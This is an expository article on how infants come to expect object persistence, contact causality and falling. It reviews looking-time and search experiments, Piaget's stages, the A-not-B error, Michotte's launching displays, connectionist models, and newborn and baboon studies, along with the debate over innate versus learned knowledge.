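# How infants acquire concepts of object persistence, causality and gravity, and what is innate or learned

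## The question and the ways of testing infants

Well before they can talk, infants, like adults, expect a toy to go on existing when a cushion covers it, one object to set another moving by touching it, and things to fall when nothing holds them up. Developmental psychologists study how these expectations arise. Their work continues an old philosophical argument about where knowledge comes from, in which Plato and Aristotle took opposite sides. Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* describes today's two camps. Nativists about some body of knowledge hold that it belongs to a person's initial state, or develops from that state without outside input, while empiricists hold that people acquire it through experience. Both now argue from experiments on babies and young animals.

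Someone watching a ball roll across a kitchen table has three expectations about it. If it passes behind a cereal box, they look for it at the far side. If it hits a spoon, they expect the spoon to move, and if it reaches the edge of the table, they expect it to fall. Spelke (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, starts from a similar scene and notes that most of adults' predictions come true, though they get some details wrong, such as the path of a ball that rebounds or falls. Object persistence, which the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget called object permanence, is the expectation that the ball goes on existing behind the box and keeps its place or path there. Causality, in the narrow sense that matters for infants, is the expectation that lifeless objects affect one another's motion by touching. Gravity here means only the expectation that unsupported things fall.

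A baby cannot say where a hidden ball will come out, or follow an instruction to point to the place. Most infants begin to reach for objects between three and six months of age, and newborns see fine detail and motion poorly. A baby who fails a test may therefore have missed the motion, forgotten the ball or lacked the arm control to reach it. For this reason Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, gives success on a task more weight than failure. But success can also mislead, because a baby can follow a visible ball with its eyes without knowing anything about balls. Spelke (1994), in a second article of that year, set a stricter standard, under which a creature knows something about its surroundings when it systematically uses that knowledge to infer what it cannot perceive. Because of this standard, many infant experiments hide the decisive part of an event.

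### Four claims about origins

In *Is Empiricism Innate?*, Wang and Feigenson asked a hundred adults when basic mental abilities first appear. The average guesses ranged from about eleven months to nearly three years, more than eight times the ages that published experiments suggest. The adults credited learning or teaching in 77% of their explanations. Researchers know the ages better, but an ability that appears early could still be learned, and people have used the word "innate" to make at least four different claims.

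The simplest claim of innateness is that an expectation is present at birth. Evidence that newborns show the expectation in their first days, or that an animal shows it the first time it sees the relevant event, would support this claim. But the brain is active before birth and can prepare for what it will later perceive. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) cites recordings from fetal mice whose retinal cells, before any light reaches them, fire in patterns like those the eyes later receive when the animal moves.

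An expectation may also appear early and still be learned. Most of the evidence for infants' grasp of objects comes from babies of two months or more, and Carey grants that two months leaves a lot of time for learning. If infants learn these expectations, those with more exposure to an event should succeed sooner, and they should understand common events before rare ones. Carey thinks the evidence is against this. By two months a baby has seen objects disappear behind other things thousands of times and has probably never seen a rod go into a cylinder, yet infants begin to apply the same limits on motion to both at about the same age. Carey argues that learning from regularities ought to happen piece by piece. The argument has some force, but it assumes that infants store each kind of event separately. A baby who drew one general rule from all those disappearances could apply it to the first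 cylinder it saw.

Some innate abilities mature only after birth. Descartes compared innate ideas to gout, which runs in families although no baby is born with the symptoms. Stich (2011), in *The Idea of Innateness*, builds on this comparison to define a belief as innate if a person would come to have it at the right age in the normal course of events. If extra experience does not speed up an ability's development, that favours maturation as the explanation. Premature babies offer a natural test because they start seeing weeks early. Horwood, Toor and Riddell (2015), in *Convergence and Accommodation Development Is Preprogrammed in Premature Infants*, measured how 32 babies born at about 34 weeks of pregnancy, and 45 born at term, turned and focused their eyes on a target that moved nearer and farther. When age was counted from birth, the premature babies lagged behind between 8 and 13 weeks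 of age. When it was counted from their due date, they differed little from the others after the first six or seven weeks, so their extra weeks of seeing had given them no head start. The study measured eye control, so it is relevant to ideas about objects only as a model of how to test them.

Stich saw a difficulty in his own definition. Every child normally comes to believe that things fall when dropped, so the definition makes that belief innate even if the child learned it. For the same reason, the age at which all babies succeed cannot distinguish maturing from learning something that every baby has the chance to learn. Carey counts a change as learning only when the baby's experience serves as evidence. Food and light are necessary for development, but they are not evidence that objects persist. On this usage, an expectation is innate if the child has it without having learned it from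 experience of the thing in question, and it may appear long after birth.

The remaining claim is that children learn an expectation within innate limits. They need evidence, but they also have an inductive bias, an assumption that makes some generalisations easier to reach than others. Unequal learning from equal exposure would support this claim. Suppose one group of infants watched events in which an object's height determined whether a screen hid it, and another group watched as many events in which its colour determined this. If only the first group learned the rule, the evidence alone could not explain the difference. The bias could still come from months of ordinary visual experience before the test, so the same result would be stronger evidence in newborns or in animals whose past experience was known. Spelke (1998), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, described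 a range of possible theories, from knowledge that is wholly learned to knowledge that is wholly independent of encounters with objects. She judged that studies of infants had ruled out no part of this range, though they made the middle more plausible than either end.

### How to question a baby

In a manual search test, the experimenter hides a toy under a cloth while the infant watches, then sees whether the infant lifts the cloth. Piaget built his account on such observations, in which babies younger than eight or nine months typically did not search. To succeed, an infant must do more than believe the toy is still there. The infant has to remember it, treat removing the cloth as a step towards getting it, and sometimes hold back a reach that worked before. Spelke reports that babies who would fail with the cloth do reach for a toy in the dark when researchers hide it by switching off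 the lights, which leaves nothing to lift. In the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist T. G. R. Bower looked for tests that did not require reaching, and measured whether infants looked ahead to the place where a hidden moving object would reappear. Other laboratories found flaws in those experiments or could not repeat them, but Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, conclude that he was right to call for tests without search.

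Researchers chose to measure looking because babies look at things from birth and tend to look longer at what is new to them. In habituation, the experimenter shows one event repeatedly while an observer times how long the infant looks. In *Learning non-adjacent rules and non-adjacent dependencies from human actions in 9-month-old infants*, each showing ended when the infant looked away for more than two seconds, and the phase ended when average looking over three showings fell below half the average for the first three. Using the same criterion for every infant makes them comparable when the test begins. The experimenter then alternates the familiar event with a changed one, and longer looking at the changed event means that the infant can tell the two apart.

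The violation-of-expectation method, which Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman introduced for hidden objects in 1985, also measures looking time, but it compares an event that follows a physical principle with one that breaks it. In an invented example, a five-month-old sits on a parent's lap facing a small stage. A ball rolls in from the left and goes behind a screen, and the screen lifts to show the ball at rest at the right-hand end. The infant looks for an average of 40 seconds over the first three showings, and the experimenter repeats the event until the average drops below 20. The experimenter then places a wall halfway along the track, tall enough to show above the lowered screen, and the ball rolls in as before. In the expected test, the screen lifts to show the ball resting against the near side of the wall. In the unexpected test, the ball is at the right-hand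 end, beyond the wall, where a hidden hand has put it. An adult would think of solidity, the principle that two solid objects cannot occupy the same space or pass through each other, and of continuity, the principle that an object moves on a connected path and does not jump from place to place.

Suppose the infants look for 15 seconds at the expected outcome and 24 at the unexpected one. The nine extra seconds are meaningful only if nothing else about the scenes could have drawn the infants' attention. Both tests must therefore use the same ball, wall and motion up to the screen, since a brighter ball beyond the wall, for example, could attract longer looks. Half of the infants should also see the unexpected test first. The one remaining difference is where the ball stops. The right-hand end is familiar from habituation, so infants who responded only to novelty would look longer at the expected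 outcome. A ball standing apart from a wall may still be more interesting to look at than a ball touching one, so a control group sees the same two final scenes after a visible hand has set the ball down in each place. If these infants also look longer at the ball beyond the wall, the result is explained by how the scene looks rather than by the principle.

Real experiments use controls of the same kind. Margoni and colleagues describe one in which infants of four and a half months looked longer when a hand released a box in midair and the box stayed up than when the hand released it on a platform. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box. The infants had no habituation trials, which separates this method from a test of novelty. Psychologists call the response "surprise", although babies seldom make a surprised face and more often go still or sober. Infants can also look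 longer because their expectation is wrong. At seven and a half months, they look longer at a box that balances with only the middle third of its base on a narrow support, although this is physically possible. Since the late 1990s, researchers have disputed how much understanding longer looking can show.

Newborns need a simpler procedure. In a preference test, the experimenter puts two displays side by side, and an observer who does not know which display is on which side judges where the baby looks more. Even within days of birth, a steady preference shows that the baby can tell the displays apart, but not how the baby interprets them. Researchers can also add a familiarisation period before the test and see whether the preference changes. Newborns see poorly, so a null result is very weak evidence that they cannot tell the displays apart.

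In controlled rearing, experimenters raise an animal from birth or hatching in surroundings they control, so they know what it has experienced, and then show it something it has never met. Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk raised rats and cats in the dark and then put them on a "visual cliff", a platform between a shallow drop and a deep one, with a sheet of glass making both sides safe to walk on. Spelke recounts that the rats avoided the deep side at their first exposure to light. The cats at first stepped onto both sides, but within days they too avoided the deep one. Every step they had taken on the glass had been safe, so maturation of their sight explains the change better than learning does. Researchers cannot raise human babies this way, and an experiment on another species can show that evolution is able to build this kind of ability, but not whether it did so in humans.

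### The main positions

Piaget held that young infants have no representation of hidden objects and build one by acting on objects. If he was right, the ball-and-wall test should produce no difference until a baby has had months of grasping and searching.

Spelke proposes instead that infants have six innate systems of core knowledge, which emerge early, work automatically and guide later learning. Each covers its own domain, and the one for objects includes solidity and continuous motion. If she is right, infants should look longer at the ball beyond the wall as soon as they can see the display well enough, before they have handled anything.

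Baillargeon also thinks that infants start with some innate knowledge, but she attributes more of the detail to learning. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) describe an innate "shallow causal framework" of a few concepts and principles, which infants use to interpret events. Infants then learn which features matter for one kind of event at a time. They might know that a ball cannot pass through a wall but not realize that a tall ball cannot be completely hidden behind a low screen, because they do not yet consider height.

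Other researchers think infants acquire most of this knowledge through ordinary learning. Some of it would be perceptual learning, in which experience improves what a viewer can detect in a scene. The rest would be statistical learning, in which the learner picks up regularities through exposure alone. *Visual Implicit Learning Abilities in Infants at Familial Risk for Language* describes a procedure in which infants watch six coloured shapes appear one at a time. The shapes form three pairs, so the second shape of a pair always follows the first, while any other transition has a probability of one in three. Longer looking at a stream in a new order shows that the infants had registered the pairs. A baby might learn in the same way that rolling things stop at walls, and the age of success with the ball would then depend on what the baby had seen. Alison Gopnik and others who call themselves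 rational constructivists hold a similar view, but they allow innate starting theories, which the child revises and replaces as evidence comes in.

Learning accounts have the advantage of simplicity, since they need one source of knowledge and their rivals need two. Cain replies that bodies are full of specialised, evolved parts, so a mind without any would be an exception. Carey objects that a baby could learn that a shape which vanishes at one edge of a surface tends to reappear at the other, and still have learned only about shapes and edges, not about objects. In 2011 Carey knew of no mechanism by which a creature without language could get from such regularities to the concept of an object. A single working example of a learner that does so would refute the objection.

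## From 1937: Piaget and the search for hidden objects

In 1937 Piaget published *La construction du réel chez l'enfant*, a book on how babies come to understand objects, causes, space and time. He based it on observations he and his wife Valentine made of their own children, according to the Centre Jean Piaget's notice of the book (2024). In the closing chapter of the English translation, *The Construction of Reality in the Child* (1955), he treated the baby's practical intelligence as the tool the child uses to construct the world. He called the permanent object perhaps the most important thing babies construct before they can speak, in a passage reprinted in New Learning Online's *Piaget's Stages of Child Development*.

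Piaget divided the first two years into six stages, and Ginsburg and Opper (2016), in *Infancy*, give the usual ages for them. Until about four months (stages 1 and 2), a baby may keep staring at the place where a toy vanished but does nothing to get it back. Between four and ten months (stage 3), the baby will pull a partly covered toy out from under a cloth but gives up if the cloth covers it completely. In stage 4, which Ginsburg and Opper date to ten to twelve months, the baby lifts the cloth. Later researchers found that many babies do so from about eight months.

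At this point babies begin to make what psychologists call the A-not-B error. An adult hides a toy under one cloth, at place A, and the baby finds it. The adult then hides it under a second cloth, at place B, while the baby watches, but the baby searches at A. Between twelve and eighteen months (stage 5), children search wherever they last saw the toy go. They still fail at invisible displacement, in which an adult closes a toy in one hand, puts the hand under a cushion, leaves the toy there and brings out the empty hand. Children solve this between eighteen and twenty-four months (stage 6). According to *Object Concept, Development of*, Piaget credited them with the full object concept only at this stage.

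His case for construction rested on this order of events, and especially on the A-not-B error. A baby who has just lifted a cloth at A has the skill to lift one at B and plainly wants the toy, so clumsiness seems a poor explanation. Piaget concluded that the baby does not yet think of the toy as a thing with a place of its own, but still ties it to the action that revealed it at A. As children find things in one place after another, they come to locate objects by their relations to other objects rather than by their own movements. *Object Concept* (2020) describes this as a passage from egocentric to allocentric reasoning.

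Other laboratories have repeated Piaget's observations many times, but researchers dispute what they mean. For example, Piaget saw that babies of about five months failed to pick up a matchbox lying on a book, and inferred that they do not understand that an object remains separate when it shares a boundary with another. In *Insights from a Career at the Border of Developmental Psychology* (2025), the psychologist Adele Diamond recalls that her laboratory could not reproduce this at first. Her blocks resembled a book with its spine towards the baby, and she guessed that Piaget's book had its pages towards the baby, so that the thin cover stuck out. With a block of that shape, the babies failed because they brushed the edge while reaching for the toy and reflexively grasped the edge. Five-month-olds took the toy when nothing graspable was in the way.

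### Memory, inhibition and habit

Diamond explained the A-not-B error similarly. She tested 25 infants every two weeks from when each first uncovered a hidden object, at 6.5 to 8.5 months, until twelve months. She and the neuroscientist Patricia Goldman-Rakic describe the procedure in Diamond and Goldman-Rakic (1989), *Comparison of human infants and rhesus monkeys on Piaget's AB task*. The experimenter hid a toy in one of two wells in a table and covered both. The parent held the baby's arms while the experimenter called out and counted aloud, which drew the baby's eyes away from the wells. After a few seconds the baby could reach. The experimenter hid the toy in the same well until the baby had found it one to three times, then hid it in the other. Infants of 7.5 to 9 months succeeded with no delay but made the error after a delay of two to five seconds. By twelve months, the error appeared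 only after a delay of more than ten seconds.

The same experimenter gave the task to ten rhesus monkeys, with food in place of the toy. Four had lost the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, on both sides. Three had lost an area of parietal cortex, farther back, and three had had no operation. The monkeys without the prefrontal area made the A-not-B error at delays of two and five seconds and reached at random at ten, while the other six succeeded at all three delays. All ten monkeys were two to six years old and had presumably learned long before that food continues to exist under a cover. Making the error therefore does not by itself show a lack of object persistence.

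Diamond argues that infants must keep the latest hiding place in mind while suppressing a reach that has just got them a toy. She notes that some infants look at B while reaching to A, and that some reach to A even when the covers are transparent and they can see the toy at B. These observations fit her account, but others do not. When Sophian and Yengo added a third hiding place to the version with transparent covers, infants who erred reached there as often as to A, which looks more like random reaching than a failure to suppress one response. Infants also err after only watching someone else hide and reveal the toy at A, when they have no rewarded reach to suppress.

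Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and their colleagues went further in *The dynamics of embodiment* (2001), explaining the error without any concept of an object. Their model is a row of possible reaches, each with a level of activation. Seeing the toy go into B raises the activation of a reach to B, but the increase fades within seconds. Each earlier reach to A has left a memory that fades more slowly. If the wait is long enough, the reach to A is more active when the baby moves, so the baby reaches to A. In older infants, the activation at B can sustain itself through the wait.

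The group found support for its model in an experiment with no hidden toy. The experimenter drew the infants' attention to one of two lids, and infants reached to A on later trials just as they do when there is something to find. In another experiment, infants sat for the A trials and stood for the B trial, and the change of posture made younger infants search like twelve-month-olds. Neither result is easy to explain if the error comes from a false belief about where an object is. Diamond replied in *Looking closely at infants' performance and experimental procedures in the A-not-B task* that the group's procedure differed markedly from Piaget's, and that memory and inhibition explained all of the data. Her objection to the procedure is reasonable, since an infant with no toy to look for may fall back on habit more readily than one who wants something. Neither side can easily explain an older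 finding. Wellman, Cross and Bartsch pooled 30 studies in 1986 and found that the number of earlier trials at A had no effect on the error, although a habit ought to grow with repetition.

### Why looking comes before reaching

Infants do better on tests that only require them to look. When eight-month-olds have to search for a toy, they tend to search at A, the earlier hiding place, after a three-second wait, and at random after six seconds. In *Evidence of Location Memory in 8-Month-Old Infants in a Nonsearch AB Task*, Baillargeon and Graber (1988) hid a toy behind one of two screens, and a hand later brought it out. Infants of the same age looked longer when the toy came from behind the wrong screen, even after a delay at which they would have searched wrongly. Other looking-time tests suggest some grasp of object persistence by three and a half months, more than four months before babies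 lift a cloth to find a hidden object.

Many researchers explain this gap by supposing that young babies cannot yet plan to act on one thing in order to get another. Babies reach for toys in the dark by five months, which seems to confirm this. To test the explanation, Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997), in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, first taught seven-month-olds to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. The experimenter then placed either a transparent or an opaque screen between the baby and the toy, so that the baby needed the same action whether or not the toy was visible. Some trials had no toy, to show how often babies pulled the towel for its own sake.

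With the transparent screen, the twelve babies pulled the towel in on an average of 5.1 of seven trials when there was a toy and 2.3 when there was none. With the opaque screen, the averages were 3.2 and 2.5. In two further experiments, with twelve new babies each, pressing a button dropped a ledge and the toy slid down to the baby. In the second of these, the babies had practised equally with both screens. When the screen was opaque, they pressed the button on 3.6 trials with a toy and 3.5 without, so they were willing to press but took no account of whether a toy was there. The groups were small, and another 28 babies dropped out because they did not learn the action, but the three results agree, so lack of a plan cannot be the whole reason why babies leave hidden toys alone.

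Munakata and colleagues proposed that babies' knowledge of a hidden toy is a matter of degree. Babies hold a trace of the toy in memory, and the trace grows stronger with experience. A weak trace is enough for them to expect the toy to reappear and to be surprised when it doesn't, but reaching for it needs a stronger one. This also accounts for reaching in the dark, where a weak trace doesn't have to compete, as it does in the light, with the sight of a cloth where the toy was.

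### A network with a fading trace

To show that the idea could work, they built a small neural network, a program made of simple units whose connections change with training. It received a series of snapshots of a scene with a ball, a barrier or both. In the main event, the barrier moved in from the left, covered the ball at the fifth snapshot and went one step beyond. It then moved back, and the ball came back into view. The barrier could pause before returning, so the ball stayed hidden for three to seven snapshots. During that time, the input was the same whether or not a ball was behind the barrier.

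The network had to predict each snapshot from those before it. Write *x(t)* for the input at step *t* and *h(t)* for the activity of 15 internal units. Then

*h(t) = f[W·x(t) + R·h(t−1)]* and *p(t+1) = g[V·h(t)]*,

where *p(t+1)* is the predicted next snapshot, *W*, *R* and *V* are sets of connection strengths, and *f* and *g* keep activity within bounds. The term *R·h(t−1)* feeds the internal units their own previous state, and only through it can anything about the ball survive while the barrier covers it. After each step the program compared *p(t+1)* with the actual snapshot and adjusted the connections to reduce the error. In training, balls that went behind the barrier always came back, so connections that preserved a trace of the ball gave better predictions.

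The researchers measured the trace by how much more strongly the network predicted a ball, at the moment one should reappear, when a ball had gone behind the barrier than when none had. For example, hypothetical predictions of 0.7 and 0.2 would give a sensitivity of 0.5. Sensitivity rose gradually with training, and at every stage it was lower for longer hidings. After 100 rounds of training, the internal units responded to a visible ball in a consistent pattern that almost disappeared once the barrier covered the ball. After 1,000 rounds, the pattern for a hidden ball closely resembled the pattern for a visible one.

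The researchers then added a second set of output units to stand for reaching. It received input from the same internal units and made the same predictions as the first, but it began learning later and learned at a tenth of the rate. For a time, the first output was sensitive to hidden balls while the second responded only to visible ones, much like a seven-month-old's looking and reaching. When the second output was just beginning to respond to hidden balls, the researchers froze its connections and let only the internal ones keep learning. It still improved about as much as in a network with nothing frozen, because it was now receiving a stronger trace of the hidden ball. When they instead froze the internal connections and trained only the output, it improved less and still failed when balls were hidden for a long time.

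The lag between the two outputs proves nothing, since the researchers built it into the model. The freezing test is more useful because it shows that babies could begin to search as their memory of the toy improves, even if their reaching does not. The model bears on Carey's complaint that nobody had shown how a learner could get from regularities to objects, but it does not answer it, because the network received the ball and barrier on separate units and so never had to discover objects. After training on 30 objects, the network could handle five new ones that shared features with them, but the psychologist Gary Marcus found that similar networks failed when the barrier came from the other side. Munakata and colleagues expected more varied experience to fix this, but left that to be tested.

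### Two-year-olds who search in the wrong place

By age two, children solve Piaget's hardest hiding tasks. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, therefore expected them to pass a search version of a test that four-month-olds appear to pass by looking. Three times, a two-year-old saw a ball drop behind a screen and then saw it lying on the floor of a small stage. The experimenter then added a shelf, with one cup on it and another below, replaced the screen and dropped the ball again. Only 12 of 30 children correctly reached for the upper cup. In a comparison group, the experimenter hid the ball in a cup without dropping it, and 25 of 30 children chose the upper cup, which was easier to reach. When the shelf had been there from the start, 80% were right. The children were searching where they had seen the ball land before. At two and a half, 14 of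 15 succeeded.

A second experiment used a toy frog and two windows, one above the other. All 12 children who had seen the frog land on a shelf searched at the upper window after the experimenter took the shelf away, as though the frog could hang in the air. With a ball-and-wall arrangement like the one in the previous section, 47% of two-year-olds pointed to the correct side of the wall the first time, compared with 75% of those aged two and a half. Berthier and colleagues put a ramp behind a panel with four doors and left the top of the wall showing above the panel. Children did not reliably open the right door until they were three.

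The children's tendency to repeat an earlier answer explains only part of their difficulty. Diamond's account would predict this tendency, although the children had only watched the ball land and had no reach of their own to suppress. When Hood and colleagues left out the repeated showings in a fourth experiment, two-year-olds still chose correctly only 45% of the time, no better than guessing. But this test was harder in other ways, because the shelf was present on some trials and absent on others, and the children had just played a guessing game with the same windows.

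The result is awkward for Piaget's account, since a child who has completed the object concept ought to do more with it. It is least troublesome for those who, like Thelen and Smith, explain behaviour by the immediate task, because they do not think looking and searching should both reveal the same piece of knowledge. Munakata's weak trace explanation fits less well here than at seven months, because two-year-olds remember that there is a ball behind the screen but do not take the shelf into account.

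The difficulty is greater for core knowledge, because innate, lifelong knowledge should not be missing at age two. One reply is that the early knowledge is part of vision and cannot guide action, but Hood and colleagues doubt that evolution would preserve a system that tracks where things are without guiding an animal's movements. They prefer to distinguish between predicting an outcome and making sense of it afterwards. A child searching for the ball has to predict where it will stop, whereas a baby in a looking-time test sees where it ended up and need only notice that the shelf should have stopped it. Kim and Spelke had found a similar split in two-year-olds, who judged that an object looked silly when it ran off a cliff and fell straight down, but chose the spot directly below when asked to predict where it would land.

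On this reading, the babies who look longer at a ball beneath a shelf had never expected it to be on top. In *Representation of Objects and Events*, Rachel Keen, who had worked on the ramp experiments, also pointed to the different demands of the tasks. The distinction explains why two-year-olds fail, but not yet why, six months later, children can predict the outcome.

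## From 1946: seeing one object make another move

Piaget thought that babies build the idea of a cause, like the idea of an object, largely out of their own actions. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte, who published *La perception de la causalité* in 1946, held instead that people can simply see one thing make another move. All his evidence came from adults. He wrote that he would have liked to test children but had got no further than planning to. Psychologists began showing versions of his displays to infants only some decades later.

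In Michotte's best-known display, a black square slides towards a stationary red one and stops on touching it. The red square immediately moves off in the same direction at the same speed. Adults report that the black square hits the red one and makes it move. Michotte called this the launching effect, and psychologists call the display a launching event. He made the display without any real collision, by painting thick lines on a paper disc and turning the disc behind a narrow slit, so that the viewer saw a short piece of each line as a small moving block.

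This let him change one detail at a time. If the red square waits before leaving, viewers see it set off by itself. Mascalzoni's *Origins of Sensitivity to Physical Causality and Animacy* reports that a delay of only 50 milliseconds destroys the impression that the black square launched it. Turning the red square's path by 25° weakens the effect, and turning it by 90° abolishes it. Viewers may still see a launch if the black square stops just short of the red one, but a wider gap ends the impression.

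These exact limits are uncertain. Michotte and two colleagues were the only observers in many of his experiments. *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality* (White, 2025) reports repeats of fourteen of Michotte's experiments with a hundred students, which confirmed some of the results but gave different ones for delay. White also cites evidence that people rate displays with a gap or a delay as quite causal until they have seen an ordinary launching event, and then rate them lower. The infant experiments mostly use delays of half a second or a second, ten or twenty times the limit Mascalzoni gives.

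### Seeing or inferring

Michotte was arguing against a view he attributed to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. On this view, a person watching billiard balls sees only one movement and then another. After many such pairs, the person comes to expect the second movement on seeing the first, and mistakes this expectation for a connection between the balls. Saxe and Carey (2006), in *The perception of causality in infancy*, point out that regularity alone cannot explain why people see causes, since night always follows day and nobody thinks day causes night. They add that most commentators read Hume differently, as believing that the mind has an innate causal sense and projects it onto the world.

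Michotte replied that the impression comes at once and survives knowledge that contradicts it. Viewers saw a wooden ball launch a spot of light, although they knew that a ball cannot push light. Michotte reasoned that if the impression came from past experience, that experience should have prevented it here. Later work supports his claim that the process is part of vision. White describes an experiment in which flickering patterns shown to one eye at first kept people from noticing a display shown to the other. People noticed launching events sooner than similar events without a cause. The impression also doesn't match the physics. The red square stops the black one just as much as the black one moves the red, but viewers almost never report this.

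But an automatic process need not be innate. Fluent readers cannot look at a word without reading it, though they all had to learn to read. Michotte's adult subjects had watched collisions for decades, so his experiments could not show whether the impression is innate or learned.

### Running the film backwards

Four-month-olds who have habituated to a launching event look longer when it includes a delay or a gap, but this shows only that they notice delays and gaps. To find out whether infants see a cause, experimenters need to change which object does the causing while keeping the timing the same.

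In 1987 Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble did this by running a film backwards. Baillargeon describes the procedure in *Infants' understanding of the physical world*. One group of six-month-olds habituated to a film in which a red brick approached and touched a green brick, which immediately moved off. Another group habituated to the same film with a half-second pause between the contact and the green brick's departure. Each group then saw its film in reverse, so that the green brick approached and touched the red one, and the red one moved away.

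Reversing either film changes the direction of movement and which brick moves first, but not whether there is a pause. A baby who registers only where and when things move should therefore notice as much change in one film as in the other. But reversing the launching film also swaps the bricks' roles, so the brick that pushed is now pushed. This doesn't happen in the delayed film, where neither brick pushed the other. If infants see causes, those in the launching group should recover more interest.

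Infants who had watched the launching film looked reliably longer at its reversal than the delay group looked at the reversal of theirs. By Saxe and Carey's account, the delay group did not regain interest at all. A further group saw the launching film again without reversal, to check that interest was not simply drifting back. In an earlier experiment, Leslie had ruled out the possibility that infants see a launching event as a single object sliding across the screen. Infants of six and a half months regained more interest when he reversed a launching film than when he reversed a film of a single red brick covering the same distance.

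The lecture notes *Detecting Launching* take a sceptical view because infants show only that they can tell displays apart, while adults describe what they experience in all kinds of ways. A more specific worry is that a half-second pause may break the film into two separate movements, and a baby who does not link them may hardly notice their order. Reversal would then be less noticeable in the delayed film even if neither group had any notion of cause. The experiment cannot rule this out, so its interpretation depends partly on other tests without a pause.

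Leslie attributed the result to an innate visual mechanism that works in three steps. It registers how the movements are related in space and, separately, in time, combines the two into a measure of how continuous the event is, and uses that measure to assign the roles of pusher and pushed. He thought the mechanism operated from birth, regardless of what the baby knew, and gave the baby its first examples of cause and effect.

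### Building a cause out of features

Leslie Cohen, Lisa Oakes and their colleagues thought that infants come to perceive causal events gradually. Young infants would notice parts of an event, such as the contact or the pause, and only later see the whole event as one object acting on another.

They tested this with three events: a direct launch, a delayed launch, and a launch with a gap, in which the moving object stops short of the other. Suppose an infant habituates to the delayed launch. The direct launch differs from it only in having no delay, while the gap event has no delay and also adds a gap. An infant who responds to the number of changed features should find the gap event more novel, but one who sorts events by cause should find the direct launch more novel, since the other two both lack a cause. In 1990 Oakes and Cohen reported that ten-month-olds followed the causal pattern.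 Later experiments found the same pattern at about seven months, and then at six.

Cohen and Geoffrey Amsel (1998) gave the test to infants of three ages, using animated circles. Four-month-olds looked longest at the direct launch whichever event they had habituated to, as if they liked continuous movement. At five and a half months, infants who had habituated to the direct launch still preferred it, and Cohen and Amsel concluded that infants of this age respond to spatial and temporal features. At six and a quarter months, infants who had habituated to the direct launch looked longer at both non-causal events than at the launch. Those who had habituated to either non-causal event looked longer at the direct launch than at the other non-causal event.

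If Leslie's mechanism worked from birth, the youngest infants should have grouped the events the way the oldest did. The result is therefore good evidence that something changes between four and six months. It is weaker evidence that four-month-olds cannot see causes, because a strong preference for one display can hide whatever else they notice about it.

Cohen's group also built a neural network to show how the change could happen. One layer learned patterns in the objects' positions, another learned patterns in their movements, and a top layer combined the two. After training on direct, delayed, gapped, and delayed-and-gapped events, the network placed them on a scale that resembled the infants' responses. What it learned depended heavily on how often each kind of event appeared in training. This shows that a learner with only general abilities can learn to group these events correctly.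 But although the top layer has a category of smooth collisions, nothing in the network represents one object making the other move, which is what Michotte and Leslie wanted to explain.

### Newborns and baboons

If experience builds causal perception over six months, newborns should show no sign of it. Mascalzoni and her colleagues at Padua tested forty babies between 8 and 76 hours old, showing each baby two animations of grey discs side by side. In one experiment, twelve babies saw a launching event beside the same event with a one-second delay. They looked at the launching event for an average of 47 seconds and the delayed one for 30, and ten of the twelve preferred the launching event. In another, sixteen babies preferred a launching event, by 44 seconds to 30, to an animation in which the discs covered the same distances but moved in the wrong order.

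Babies might simply dislike a pause. To check this, the researchers made the second disc leave at a right angle, which weakens or abolishes the causal impression in adults, and again compared an immediate departure with a delayed one. This time the babies looked longer at the delayed version, for 50 seconds compared with 35. *The cradle of causal reasoning* (Regolin and Simion, 2013), the published report of these experiments, concludes that humans have an early and "possibly innate" mechanism for computing causality, which responds to a combination of cues in space and time.

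The study shows that babies with at most three days of visual experience respond to this combination of cues, and a preference for uninterrupted movement cannot by itself explain the right-angle result. It does not show that they see a cause, because a newborn could prefer a smooth, straight transfer of motion from one disc to the other without seeing either as the pusher, and nobody tested them with the discs' roles reversed. Mascalzoni had no explanation for why the babies preferred the delay when the path turned. The groups were small, and sixteen more babies dropped out, nearly all because they did not stay in a suitable state for testing.

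Work with other primates shows how a viewer can use these cues without using cause. Meewis, Barezzi and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons (Papio papio)*, trained baboons and human adults to touch one coloured shape after a direct launch and another after an event with both a gap and a delay. They then introduced events with only a gap or only a delay, which share one feature with the direct launch and one with the gap-and-delay event, so features alone don't favour either grouping. The correct answer in the causal condition was to group these new events with the gap-and-delay event, leaving the direct launch by itself. In the control condition, it was to group them with the direct launch.

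The 39 adults learned the causal grouping in an average of 2.7 blocks of trials and the control grouping in 8.0. Five baboons were no faster with the causal grouping, taking 24.7 blocks against 18.5 for the control. Meewis and colleagues concluded that the baboons relied on gaps and delays.

With only five baboons, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage. The baboons could also earn a reward on three trials out of four by always touching the same shape, and some drifted into doing so. Adults have words for cause, and thirteen of them mentioned causality when asked how they had sorted the videos, so the contrast with the baboons may partly reflect what adults think about the displays. Chimpanzees may be closer to humans. In another experiment, an ambiguous display looked more like a collision to them when a clear collision appeared at the same moment. Meewis and colleagues suggest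 that causal perception may have evolved after the ancestors of apes and baboons separated, about 30 million years ago, or that the two tasks measure different things.

### Contact, and things that move themselves

A baby who expects objects to move one another by touch should expect this even when the point of contact is hidden. In 1973 William Ball showed infants an object rolling behind a screen, after which a second object, half hidden at the far edge, moved away. When he removed the screen, the infants looked longer if the first object stopped short than if it touched the second. Other laboratories have since found the same result at six, eight and nine months. The infants never saw the hidden moment, so they must have inferred the contact, and a preference for smooth visible motion cannot explain the result. Baillargeon found a simpler form of the expectation at two and a half months.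 Infants looked longer when a rolling cylinder hit a wheeled toy bug and the bug stayed put, or when the bug moved without being hit. Over the following months, infants learn what determines how far a struck object should travel.

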